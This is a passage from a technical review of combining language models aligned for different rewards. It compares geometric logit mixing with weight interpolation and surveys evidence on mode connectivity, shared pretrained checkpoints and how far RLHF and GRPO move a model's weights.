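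The no-dip test can fail even when every policy on the path is optimal. Suppose one answer scores 1 on the first reward only and another scores 1 on the second only, with a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1. At µ = 0.25, the optimal policy gives the second answer 0.7 percent of the time, while the straight line between the endpoints is at 25 percent. The policy switches answers around µ = 0.5 because the KL penalty is so weak that the policy nearly always gives the answer with the higher weighted reward. A dip in a plot against λ is therefore evidence of a bad blend only if models retrained at the same preferences don't show it.

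The equality λ = µ requires both endpoints to be trained with the same β. If the second endpoint was trained with half the β of the first, its reward is weighted twice as heavily in its log-probabilities, and an even mixture is optimal for µ = 2/3 instead of 0.5. This is a problem for anyone who mixes released models without knowing what β their developers used.

### Mixing an endpoint with its reference

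The reference policy is the optimum for a reward of zero. Mixing it with an endpoint, with a share λ for the endpoint, is therefore optimal for the reward λR at penalty β. That is the same as the reward R at penalty β/λ:

πref(y)^(1−λ) · π(y)^λ ∝ πref(y) exp( R(y) / (β/λ) )

Mixing a trained policy evenly with the reference has the same effect as doubling the penalty. In the three-answer example, an even mixture of the helpful endpoint and the reference gives A 63 percent, B 9 percent and C 28 percent, exactly as training with β = 1 would. Setting λ above 1 has the same effect as using a weaker penalty in training.

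Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, tested this identity against models retrained at each penalty. They first used a small summarization model with a simple reward for summaries of the right length. The mixtures and the retrained models earned similar rewards and produced similar distributions of lengths. In the second test, a larger model summarized Reddit posts at values of λ from 0.5 to 10, and another language model compared the summaries for 1,000 posts. The mixtures and the retrained models generally performed alike, even for λ above 1. In other experiments, very large values of λ led to incoherent text. *DeRaDiff* (2026) applies the same identity to diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise.

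Mixing logits requires running two models for every token. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) notes that this doubles decoding time and memory. Averaging the weights instead avoids this overhead, and Liu and colleagues found that it was feasible but performed worse.

### When averaging weights averages logits

Averaging weights is exactly the same as mixing logits if the logits are a linear function of the weights that differ. Shi and colleagues give the case in which only the last linear layer differs. That layer multiplies a vector z, which the earlier layers compute, by a matrix W. Since the earlier layers are identical, both endpoints have the same z, and

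[(1−λ)W1 + λW2] z = (1−λ)W1z + λW2z

Fine-tuning usually changes many layers, and then the equality is only approximate. Rame and colleagues show in their Lemma 4 how good the approximation is when the endpoints are close. Write f(θ) for a model's output on some input, and expand it around the blend θ(λ). The first endpoint is at a displacement of λ(θ1 − θ2) from the blend and the second at −(1−λ)(θ1 − θ2). Weighting the two outputs by 1−λ and λ makes the first-order terms cancel, which leaves

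(1−λ)f(θ1) + λf(θ2) = f(θ(λ)) + an error of order ‖θ1 − θ2‖²

The next term in the expansion gives an error of roughly ½λ(1−λ)dᵀHd, where d is the difference between the endpoints and H is the Hessian of f. For a given pair of endpoints, this error is largest near the midpoint.

Attention layers show where such errors come from. An attention layer computes a query vector for one token and a key vector for another, and their product determines how much the first token draws on the second. Suppose each vector is a single number, so that the score is qk. Endpoints with (q, k) = (1.1, 1) and (1, 1.1) both have a score of 1.1, but their midpoint (1.05, 1.05) has a score of 1.1025, an error of 0.0025. Doubling each endpoint's change from (1, 1) gives (1.2, 1) and (1, 1.2), which both have a score of 1.2. Their midpoint has a score of 1.21, so the error is 0.01, four times as large. If the endpoints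 differed only in q, there would be no error. Averaging adapter matrices separately produces cross terms for the same reason.

The lemma holds whether f stands for logits or for probabilities. When the endpoints are close, a blend therefore approximates both the geometric mixture and the average of the probabilities, because these two mixtures differ only to second order. In the example, the endpoints are far apart and the two mixtures give C very different probabilities. The lemma does not determine which mixture a blend of such models would resemble.

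It also does not specify how far apart the endpoints can be and still count as close. Rame and colleagues argue that pre-training keeps fine-tuned weights near each other, but a bound on the error would also require the second derivatives.

Endpoints can also compute the same function with very different weights. A model with (q, k) = (1, 1) and one with (−1, −1) both have an attention score qk of 1. At interpolation coefficient λ the score is (1−2λ)², so it falls to 0.25 at λ = 0.25 and to zero at the midpoint. If every score in an attention layer falls to zero, each token attends equally to all the tokens available to it, regardless of relevance. Logit mixing is unaffected because the two models' outputs are identical.

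Shi and colleagues compared weight interpolation with logit mixing on two T5-large models, one trained for relevance and the other for factuality. The two methods performed comparably at first. They then reversed the signs of the query and key matrices in the last two layers of one model, which left its behaviour unchanged, and interpolation performed noticeably worse than logit mixing. Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to produce such a reversal, because the query and key weights would both have to pass through zero from the starting values the two models share. But the test shows that the models' behaviour alone cannot determine whether their weights will interpolate well.

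### A network that no blend makes optimal

Shi and colleagues' Theorem 2 shows that, for some networks, rewards and preferences, no interpolation of the endpoints' weights is optimal under the usual KL penalty (called "reverse" KL, to distinguish it from the version with the two policies exchanged). The theorem also covers several other penalties.

Their proof for KL uses a network with three possible answers, three hidden units and two layers of weights. Each of the three rewards gives 1 to its own answer and 0 to the others. The reference is uniform and β = 1. Endpoint i has only two nonzero weights, a 1 leading into hidden unit i and a 1 leading from it to answer i. Its logits are therefore 1 for answer i and 0 for the rest, which is optimal for reward i.

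Interpolating with coefficients λ1, λ2 and λ3 multiplies both weights on path i by λi, so the logits are λ1², λ2² and λ3². Suppose a user's preference weights are 0, 1/3 and 2/3. The optimal logits are then t, t + 1/3 and t + 2/3 for any t, since adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. To produce these logits, the coefficients would have to be their square roots, which add up to at least 1.39. Interpolation coefficients must add up to 1, so no interpolated model is optimal for this user.

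For an even blend of the second and third endpoints, the optimal logits are (0, ½, ½), but interpolation halves the weights in both layers and gives (0, ¼, ¼). The blend's logits are optimal for β = 2, so it balances the two rewards correctly but stays too close to the reference policy.

Shi and colleagues do not calculate how much reward is lost, but the calculation is easy for such a small network. For preference weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the best blend has coefficients of about 0, 0.3 and 0.7. This blend achieves 88 percent of the optimal policy's improvement in penalized reward over the reference, so the user loses fairly little in the construction that disproves the guarantee.

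This existence proof shows that no theorem can guarantee optimal blends for every network and every set of rewards. It doesn't show how often blends fall short, or by how much, in language models fine-tuned from a shared checkpoint. The theorem puts no limit on the distance between endpoints, and this network is an unfavourable case. It would produce the uniform reference if all its weights were zero, and a small change from zero to either layer alone has no effect on the logits. The first-order terms that make Lemma 4 useful are therefore absent. In a network with large weights, small changes normally have first-order effects.

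Shi and colleagues add that even when an optimal blend exists, the λ that gives it may depend on µ in a complicated way. In their experiments, logit mixing generally did better than weight interpolation, but this result doesn't follow from the theorem.

### What the endpoints must preserve

The geometric mixture can recover a compromise only if the endpoints retain information about it. Shi and colleagues' Theorem 3 concerns penalties that can erase this information. KL is an f-divergence, a penalty that applies a convex function f to the ratio π(y)/πref(y). With KL, the slope of f becomes infinitely steep as the ratio approaches zero, so an optimal policy gives nonzero probability to every response that the reference policy could produce. Shi and colleagues call a function with this property a barrier. Total variation and chi-squared are also f-divergences, but they have no barrier.

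According to the theorem, without a barrier, every method of combining endpoints can fail by an arbitrarily large amount on some rewards, whether it combines weights or outputs. An example is training with no penalty. Answer 1 scores 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second, and answer 2 scores the reverse. Of answers 3 and 4, one is a good compromise that scores ½ on both rewards, and the other scores 0 on both. The first endpoint always gives answer 1 and the second always gives answer 2, whichever of the other two is the good compromise, so no method can identify it from the endpoints alone.

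A weak KL penalty preserves the information, but in very small probabilities. If β in the three-answer example is 0.1 instead of 0.5, each endpoint gives the compromise answer C only about 0.03 percent of the time, while the optimal even mixture still gives C 79 percent of the time. Suppose imperfect training leaves C at 0.0045 percent in both endpoints, an error of about 2 in its log-probability. The error would be hard to detect by sampling from the endpoints, but it reduces C's share of the mixture to 33 percent.

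Theorem 4 bounds the mixture's shortfall due to such errors. Suppose that each trained endpoint's log-probability for every response is within L of the ideal endpoint's, and that KL(πref ‖ π) is at most C for both the trained and the ideal endpoints. Then the shortfall is at most 2·exp(C)·L. The proof measures the shortfall as a KL divergence from the optimal policy, so the loss in penalized reward is β times as large.

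The exponential factor is already about 148 at C = 5, but a shorter argument gives a bound without it. Averaging log-probabilities that are each off by at most L gives an average off by at most L, and normalizing adds at most another L. The mixture's log-probabilities are therefore within 2L of the optimal ones, and its loss in penalized reward is at most 2βL. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) uses the same two steps to show that a reward error of at most ε shifts the optimal log-probabilities by at most 2ε/β. If the endpoints are off only because of such reward errors, the mixture loses at most 4ε for any β.

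In the example with β = 0.1 and an error of 2, this bound is 0.4, while the true loss is about 0.05. The loss is small because A and B score almost as well as C on the combined reward, even though the policy's behaviour has changed a lot. The theorem is difficult to apply to language models because L must cover every response, including those that training almost never samples. Small errors per token also accumulate, so an error of 0.01 on each of 300 tokens can add up to 3.

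### Whole responses and single tokens

So far we have treated each response as a single item. For real language models, the normalizing constant of the geometric mixture is a sum over all possible responses, which has too many terms to compute. MOD and Liu and colleagues' method therefore mix the next-token probabilities and normalize them at every step, which gives a different policy from the geometric mixture over whole responses.

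At each step, the token-by-token method divides by

z = Σ p1(token)^(1−µ) · p2(token)^µ

where p1 and p2 are the endpoints' probabilities for the next token. This sum is 1 if the endpoints agree and less than 1 if they don't. Dividing by it therefore raises the probability of responses that pass through points of disagreement. A response with ten steps at z = 0.9 gains a factor of about 2.9 over one on which the endpoints agree throughout. The exact mixture divides every response by the same constant, so it gives no such advantage.

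Chan and colleagues compared whole-response mixing with token-by-token mixing using GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They combined its predictions for two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and scored 200 completions. Token-by-token mixing gave too much probability to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan", because a generic first word is likely after either prompt and the method ignores how poorly the rest of the sentence will fit. As a check, they scored the same completions with a prompt that asked for a physicist and author. The correlation with these scores was 0.958 for the whole-response mixture and 0.090 for the token-by-token one. Their method for approximating the whole-response mixture generates many partial responses in parallel and repeatedly favours those that fit it best, which takes more computation.

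The gap also affects Shi and colleagues' Theorem 1, which concerns the most probable response under the mixture. This response has the highest reference probability of all those whose combined reward reaches a certain threshold. MOD looks for it by choosing the best token at each step and may miss it, which Shi and colleagues list as a limitation.

Weight interpolation has the same limitation, because even if the logits were perfectly linear in the weights, the blended model would match only the token-by-token mixture. Retraining can in principle avoid this limitation, because training on whole responses can teach a model which first words lead to good endings. Liu and colleagues' close match with retrained models suggests that the gap is often small when an endpoint is mixed with its own reference. Two endpoints trained for opposed goals may disagree at many more tokens, which could make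 the gap larger.

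## Evidence that a shared starting checkpoint matters

Neither theory establishes how similar two endpoints must be for their blends to behave well. Experiments partly answer this by showing that endpoints usually need to start from the same network, and that this network must already have had some training. Most of these experiments measured loss or accuracy on a task, not alignment rewards. The equivalent of a dip in reward is a rise in loss, called a barrier.

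### How much training the endpoints must share

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) studied how much the randomness of training affects where a network ends up. They trained an image classifier for some number of steps, copied it, and finished training both copies on the same images, but in different random orders and with different random distortions. They then measured the error of 30 evenly spaced models on the line between the copies. They defined the barrier as the highest error on the line minus the average error of the endpoints, and treated anything under 2 percent as no barrier.

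When two copies of a network began training from the same random weights, only LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, showed no rise in error along the line between the trained copies. For the larger networks, error along that line rose to the level of random guessing, even though both trained copies were accurate. Copying the networks later in training lowered this barrier until it disappeared.

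| Network | Dataset | Share of training completed before copies stayed connected |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

Copies made later also have less training time in which to move apart, which alone might have explained the result. Frankle and colleagues therefore repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments, training every pair for the full length after the split. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiments, so the result depended on the state of the network at the split rather than the remaining training time.

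Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, compared classifiers fine-tuned from ImageNet weights with classifiers trained from random weights, on chest X-rays, photographs, clip art and quick sketches. Two runs from the pretrained weights had no performance barrier between them, and some interpolated networks did slightly better than both endpoints. On the three datasets other than X-rays, test error on the line through the endpoints typically stayed within about half a percentage point of its average. Two runs from random weights had clear barriers between them, even when they started from the same random weights.

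The pretrained runs also ended closer together, but distance alone cannot explain the barrier. On clip art, the endpoints were 178 apart for pretrained runs and 822 apart for runs from random weights. On X-rays, the distances differed much less, at 200 and 255, but there was still a barrier only between the runs from random weights.

### The same function at distant weights

Permutation symmetry is part of the explanation. Like the sign reversal in attention layers, it lets very different weights compute the same function. For example, suppose a network has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden units. Unit 1 takes x1 as input and adds its activation to the output, while unit 2 takes x2 and subtracts its activation. Swapping the units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, gives a second network with exactly the same behaviour.

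Averaging the two networks' weights gives a network in which each hidden unit takes in half of x1 and half of x2, and has an outgoing weight of zero, the average of +1 and −1. The averaged network therefore outputs zero for every input, even though the two original networks compute the same function.

Real networks have far more possible orderings. Each feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, has 3,072 hidden units, and the number of ways to order them has more than 9,000 digits. Nothing ensures that the same unit will have the same role in two networks trained separately. Networks fine-tuned from one checkpoint inherit its roles, which would change only if fine-tuning reorganized the network. This would also explain why identical random weights did not help in the larger networks, because units have no useful roles to inherit before training.

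Transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models, have further symmetries. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) describes several. One can reorder the attention heads in a layer, or multiply a head's query matrix by an invertible matrix and cancel the change in its key matrix. Shi and colleagues used a symmetry of this second kind, a sign reversal, to break interpolation. One can also rotate the vector that passes from layer to layer, as long as every matrix that reads or writes it is rotated to match.

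### Aligning models that were trained separately

If symmetry causes the barrier, interpolating between equivalent versions of the two models that match each other should remove it. Li and Shen tested this on pairs of released models with the same architecture but separate pretraining. In each Pythia pair, for example, one model was trained on a large text collection and the other on the same collection without duplicates. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 13 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens.

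| Pair | Endpoints | Worst plain blend | Worst blend after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 71 and 64 | 36,100 | 82 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 18 and 18 | 1,760 | 22 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 13 and 13 | 558 | 16 |
| Hugging Face test models, 1.8 billion | 16 and 15 | 27,900 | 27 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 11 and 11 | 36,400 | 52 |

Making the two sets of weights as similar as possible lowered the loss barrier only from 6.28 to 6.04 for the 160-million-parameter pair, and raised it for a 410-million-parameter pair. Learned matching, the method of *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025), lowered the smaller pair's barrier to 0.39. It uses gradient descent to adjust the transformations of one model so that the blends have lower loss. Li and Shen reduced the barrier further, to 0.18, by improving the choice of transformations and applying them to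 both models. They also prove that transforming one model could in principle achieve the same result, so the benefit of transforming both must come from easier optimization.

The alignment takes much less compute than pretraining. For the largest Pythia pair, it took four A6000 GPUs about a day and used about 164 million tokens, compared with roughly 300 billion in pretraining. But each new pair needs its own run unless its endpoints come from a shared checkpoint.

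The perplexities also overstate how good the aligned blends are, because Li and Shen trained the transformations on the same corpus they used for testing. After alignment, a blend with a 10 percent share of the second 6.9-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 9.7, lower than either endpoint's, while the equivalent plain blend had 16.2. Alignment cannot change the endpoints' behaviour, but it seems to have fitted the blends somewhat to Wikipedia text. Perplexity rises from 9.7 at that blend to 15.7 at the midpoint, a larger increase than a comparison with the endpoints suggests.

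On other tests, the aligned blends scored well below the original model. The original 1-billion-parameter Pythia model answered 84 percent of one set of science questions correctly, the aligned blend 64 percent, and the plain blend 36 percent. On a second set, the scores were 57, 37 and 29 percent. Alignment can therefore prevent a complete collapse when unrelated models are blended, but it is a poor substitute for a shared checkpoint.

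### Fine-tuned language models

In *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022) looked for barriers between copies of T5-base fine-tuned on tasks including MNLI, which involves judging whether one sentence follows from another. Copies that saw the training data in different orders were connected. Copies that started from the pretrained weights plus different random noise were generally connected too.

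Freezing T5 and training adapters, small modules inserted between its layers, gave a different result. When two sets of adapters started from different random values, performance dropped significantly between them. Both sets used the same frozen model, but the interpolated weights had no common starting point. LoRA has a similar weakness when its two factors, B and A, are averaged separately, because one of them usually starts at random values. Averaging the full corrections BA avoids this mismatch because every correction starts at zero.

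Qin and colleagues tested how connectivity depends on the amount of pretraining by pretraining RoBERTa-base, a relative of BERT, from scratch and fine-tuning pairs of models from successive checkpoints. With full fine-tuning, the drop between endpoints had disappeared after 6,250 pretraining steps, about 5 percent of the computation used to pretrain BERT. A small part of the training was also enough for the image classifiers.

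They also fine-tuned one copy of T5 on MNLI and another on ANLI, a different dataset for the same task. This pairing is closer to a trade-off between two rewards. As the blend moved towards the ANLI endpoint, MNLI performance fell and ANLI performance rose, both almost monotonically. Neither score fell well below both of its endpoint values, although this is a weaker requirement than the no-dip test. For two less related tasks, MNLI and sentiment classification, more pretraining widened the range of blends that did well on both.

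### Separate groups from one checkpoint

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) showed in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* that a shared checkpoint does not guarantee connectivity. They studied 100 copies of BERT fine-tuned on MNLI, which differed only in the order of the training data and the random starting values of a newly added output layer. The models fell into two groups. Blending models from the same group generally kept the loss low, but blending models from different groups raised it.

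Ordinary test scores hardly distinguish the groups, which averaged 84.4 and 83.9 percent on MNLI. Juneja and colleagues then used trick questions in which the second sentence reuses the words of the first but doesn't follow from it, such as "the judge thanked the clerk" and "the clerk thanked the judge". The larger group got 30 percent of these right and the smaller one 10 percent. Models in the smaller group seem to compare the words and largely ignore the syntax. On a second task, detecting duplicate questions, longer training did not bring the groups together, and models near the middle of a group became more firmly part of it. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, only one model in 48 was disconnected from the rest.

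Permutation symmetry probably does not explain these barriers. Juneja and colleagues tried to align the neurons within each attention head and found that the best match kept the neurons in their original order, though they note that they may have missed some permutations.

Groups like these are easy to miss. The smaller MNLI group had 12 members, so only about 21 percent of randomly chosen pairs would have one model in each group. Qin and colleagues ran each experiment three times. If T5 had groups of the same relative sizes, there would be about an even chance that none of three random pairs would show a barrier.

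The problem may be less severe for other models. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer. Its fine-tuned copies did not form clear groups, although some barriers were about as large as BERT's. A forum post, *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, argues from this and similar results that fine-tuning gives more consistent outcomes when pretraining is closer to convergence. This is plausible, but RoBERTa's training objective and settings also differ slightly from BERT's.

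The new output layer also matters. Juneja and colleagues found much smaller barriers when they trained that layer alone before fine-tuning the rest of the network. RLHF normally keeps the language model's existing output layer, which removes this source of divergence. However, helpfulness and harmlessness endpoints are trained for different goals, unlike the BERT copies, which were all trained for the same one.

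### Averaging weights and averaging features

A low loss along the line reveals little about what happens inside the blended models. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, compared the models' features, the vectors of activations that each layer produces. They call two endpoints cross-task linear if, at every layer ℓ and for every λ,

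f⁽ℓ⁾((1−λ)θ1 + λθ2) ≈ (1−λ) f⁽ℓ⁾(θ1) + λ f⁽ℓ⁾(θ2)

where f⁽ℓ⁾ gives the features for some input. This is a much stronger property than connectivity of loss, since it constrains thousands of numbers at each layer instead of one average score. It also applies to endpoints trained for different tasks, while the usual definition of linear mode connectivity requires two endpoints that do about equally well on the same task.

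If cross-task linearity held exactly, there would be no barrier in the standard training loss. The blend's logits would be the average of the endpoints' logits, and because the standard loss is a convex function of the logits, the blend's loss could not exceed the average of the endpoints' losses. Zhou and colleagues prove a version of this for endpoints with equal loss. The absence of a barrier does not imply cross-task linearity, because a blend could reach a low loss with quite different features.

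The argument does not carry over to rewards, because a model's average reward depends on how often it gives each response and is not a concave function of the logits. This is why a reward could dip in the earlier two-answer example even though the mixture averaged the logits exactly. If cross-task linearity held, weight interpolation would behave like token-by-token logit mixing, including any dips in reward that such mixing produces.

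Zhou and colleagues first tested the property on pairs of small image classifiers trained on digits rotated by different angles or on different sets of object categories. The blended model's features had nearly the same direction and length as the average of the two models' features, even where the two models' features differed noticeably. In a related test on ImageNet, they combined fine-tuned models three at a time, and the accuracy from averaging the weights correlated with the accuracy from averaging the logits.

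Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, repeated the measurement on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a more recent language model, with LoRA updates for six tasks, including safety. The cosine similarity between actual and predicted features was 0.93 to 0.98, where 1 means the same direction. To test whether the remaining discrepancy causes merged models to fail, Zhu computed, for each prompt, the part of the merged model's activations that the separate effects of the two updates did not account for, and removed it while the model was running. This repaired none of the damage in merges that had collapsed.

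Zhu concludes that the updates' separate effects cause the collapse and that their interaction only accompanies it. A merge can therefore fail even when its features are almost perfectly linear. These experiments added the two updates at strengths of up to 1.2 each, so they include merges that interpolation never produces, because in interpolation the two strengths always add up to 1.

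## How far alignment training moves the weights

Two endpoints trained from the same checkpoint can still end up too far apart to interpolate well. The gap between averaging weights and averaging logits grows roughly with the square of the distance between the endpoints. RLHF penalizes changes in a model's outputs, but the weights can move a long way while the outputs stay almost the same.

### Distance in outputs and distance in weights

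For a small weight update Δ, the KL divergence between the old and new policies is approximately

KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to moving the weights in each direction. A limit on KL therefore restricts movement tightly in sensitive directions and loosely in the others. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use this to bound the length of a training step. If the step changes the policy by a KL of at most K, and the sensitivity is at least m in every direction of the update, the step's length is at most about √(2K/m). For K = 0.01, this gives 0.14 if m is 1, but 14 if m is 0.0001. The bound gives no usable number for a whole training run, because it covers only a single small step and they consider that measuring the sensitivity, or curvature, directly takes too much computation in large reasoning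 models.

The symmetries described earlier make the sensitivity zero in some directions, so the weights can move any distance along them while the KL stays at zero. A small KL therefore doesn't by itself show that two models are close in weight space. Ordinary training does little to push the weights along these directions, though, because the reward doesn't change along them either.

The two distances also did not rise and fall together in experiments on forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions and tool use. They compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given answers, with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and makes the better ones more likely. At the same accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models kept more of their ability on unrelated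 benchmarks.

To find out what predicts forgetting, they trained many copies of a small image classifier and fitted forgetting as a quadratic function of each candidate measure. The R² was 0.96 for KL from the original model, measured on the new task, 0.34 for the total change in the weights, and 0.58 for two more refined measures of weight change. Some models forgot little despite large weight changes, while others forgot a lot after small ones. The best predictor was KL(π0 ‖ π), where π0 is the original model. The RLHF penalty uses the reverse, KL(π ‖ π0), which had an R² of 0.93. For the language models, the fit with KL was looser, with an R² of 0.71.

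### What keeps updates small

The KL penalty seems to have little effect on how many weights change. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using GRPO with and without the penalty. The share of weights that stayed the same was 69.8 percent with it and 68.8 percent without it. These figures don't measure how far each weight moved, but many recent reasoning runs drop the penalty and their updates are still small.

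A low learning rate limits movement more directly. Adam, the usual training algorithm, rescales each weight's gradient so that one step moves the weight by roughly the learning rate, whether the gradient is large or small. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, used a learning rate of 0.000003 for 400 steps. At that rate, a weight of 0.02 would move by only about 0.0012, or 6 percent, even if every step pushed it in the same direction. Rates above about 0.000005 made training unstable.

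PPO and GRPO also clip their policy updates. They compute the ratio of each sampled token's probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that generated it, and once that ratio leaves a narrow band, the objective gives no incentive to push it further. Zhu and colleagues show that, for small steps, clipping alone keeps each step's KL small. They also observed bounded KL in a run without a KL penalty.

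On-policy sampling, in which a model learns from its own responses, can make a model correct with less change to its outputs. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60 percent of the time and two correct answers 30 and 10 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness can keep the two correct answers in proportion, at 75 and 25 percent, which is a KL of 0.92 from the original model. Supervised training on only the rarer correct answer can also make the model always right, but learning that data perfectly takes a KL of 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the correct policy with the smallest KL from the starting model.

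Learning from wrong answers does not appear to explain why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. A method that learned only from the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO, while SimPO, which learns from pairs of good and bad answers prepared in advance, behaved like supervised fine-tuning. In the image experiment, supervised training on labels chosen to minimize KL caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the advantage comes from the target distribution rather than the algorithm.

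Low-rank adapters (LoRA) confine each matrix's update to a few directions and usually leave some matrices unchanged, but they don't limit the update's size. Zhu and colleagues trained adapters at learning rates of 0.00001 to 0.0001, well above the rate that Miahi and Belilovsky used for full training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical report on reinforcement learning, found that LoRA moved the attention and feed-forward weights about one-seventh as far as full fine-tuning did and left the embeddings and output layer unchanged. But the LoRA run used a 32-billion-parameter model in 4-bit precision and the full run used a 14-billion-parameter model, so the adapter may not account for the whole difference.

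### How many weights change

Mukherjee and colleagues compared released models with their starting checkpoints, counting a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. They found that 68.5 to 96 percent of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning or preference training, compared with 6 to 15 percent after supervised fine-tuning. Several of the preference-trained models used DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model.

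The fixed threshold exaggerates the first range. Most of these models use BF16, a 16-bit number format in which the spacing between neighbouring values depends on their size. Around 0.001 the spacing is about 0.000008, which is below the threshold, so a weight can move to the next available value and still count as unchanged. In Mukherjee and colleagues' appendix, lowering the threshold to 0.00000001 reduces the share of unchanged weights from 96 to 72 percent for one model and from 81 to 52 percent for another. The appendix also lists a model with 53 percent of weights unchanged under the original threshold, which is below the range in the main text.

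Zhu and colleagues instead counted weights whose BF16 values were exactly equal. The table combines their figures with the strictest figures from Mukherjee and colleagues, which are in the DPO, KTO and PPO rows.

| Training | Starting checkpoint | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on a reasoning model's outputs | Qwen 1.5B | 2.8% |
| SFT on maths and code | Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.6% |
| SFT on maths | Qwen3-14B-Base | 18.8% |
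| DPO | Tulu 3 8B | 76.0% |
| DPO | Tulu 3 70B | 87.6% |
| KTO, a related preference method | Eurus 7B | 71.8% |
| PPO on maths | Mistral 7B | 52.5% |
| GRPO on maths | Qwen3-14B-Base | 68.3% |
| GRPO on maths | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 91.7% |
| Long reasoning RL | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 36–38% |

Long reasoning runs change more weights than short ones. Three shorter GRPO runs from the same 1.5-billion-parameter checkpoint left 46 to 54 percent of the weights unchanged. But the number of steps is a poor predictor of how many weights change when comparing different models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for about 8,000 steps, yet 86 percent of its weights were unchanged by Mukherjee and colleagues' looser count.

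DPO can change few of a model's weights or nearly all of them. Mukherjee and colleagues found that it left 81 percent of weights unchanged when the model had first had supervised training on similar data, but only about 7 percent when it had not. Supervised training on a model's own correct answers left 91 percent unchanged. They conclude that the most important factor is how closely the training data resembles what the model would already write. This agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' results, including the one for SimPO, where another model had written the bad answers. However, the released models in the comparison may also have been trained with different learning rates, so it does not isolate the effect of the data.

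*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports measurements that don't fit this pattern. It compared versions of Qwen3-14B and found that about 98 percent of weights had changed in all of them, whether they were trained with reinforcement learning or supervised training. The total change after reinforcement learning was similar to the change in one supervised version and slightly smaller than in the other. A different numerical format or starting checkpoint could explain the conflict with the other studies.

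Neither Mukherjee and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues measured a PPO model trained on a helpfulness or harmlessness reward, the kind of endpoint this method was designed for. The PPO model in the table was trained on maths.

### How much of the sparsity is rounding

Training software usually keeps a precise 32-bit master copy of the weights and rounds it to BF16 whenever the model runs. A weight of 0.02 must move by about 0.00008 before its BF16 value changes. At Miahi and Belilovsky's learning rate, that takes around 26 steps in the same direction. In the five models they measured, which had between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, about 99 percent of the weights received a nonzero gradient at each step, but about 99 percent of the BF16 values did not change.

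In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the 32-bit and BF16 weights of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, during a GRPO run. Each step changed 99.5 percent of the 32-bit weights but only 0.6 percent of the BF16 ones. When they rounded the same weights to FP16, a finer format, 2.4 percent changed, and when they rounded them to an 8-bit format, less than 0.1 percent did. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training entirely in 32-bit precision and got the same performance, but every weight changed. Rounding therefore explains why so many weights stay exactly equal, although the underlying changes are still small.

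Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding makes the sparsity visible but argue that it doesn't fully explain it. They compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of weights that changed in both by the number that changed in either. This ratio averaged 0.58 in the query matrices of one layer, compared with 0.43 expected by chance. When they rotated or reordered the weights of a layer without changing the model's function, the overlap with an ordinary run fell to the level expected by chance in that layer.

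They take this as evidence that the pretrained model's structure steers the updates. But rounding could produce some of the same pattern, because the values a stored weight can take are closer together near zero, so in every run a small update is more likely to change a small weight than a large one. Rotating a layer also changes which of its weights are small. Their measurements of whole matrices are stronger evidence because they don't depend on counting changed weights. Reinforcement learning hardly rotated the directions in which each matrix acts most strongly, while supervised fine-tuning rotated them much more. Two Llama 3 models trained with DPO and SimPO showed the same stability as the reasoning models.

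Because these sparse updates overlap, they may interfere with each other when someone interpolates between two endpoints. Whether two changes to the same weight conflict depends on their signs, which these counts don't include.

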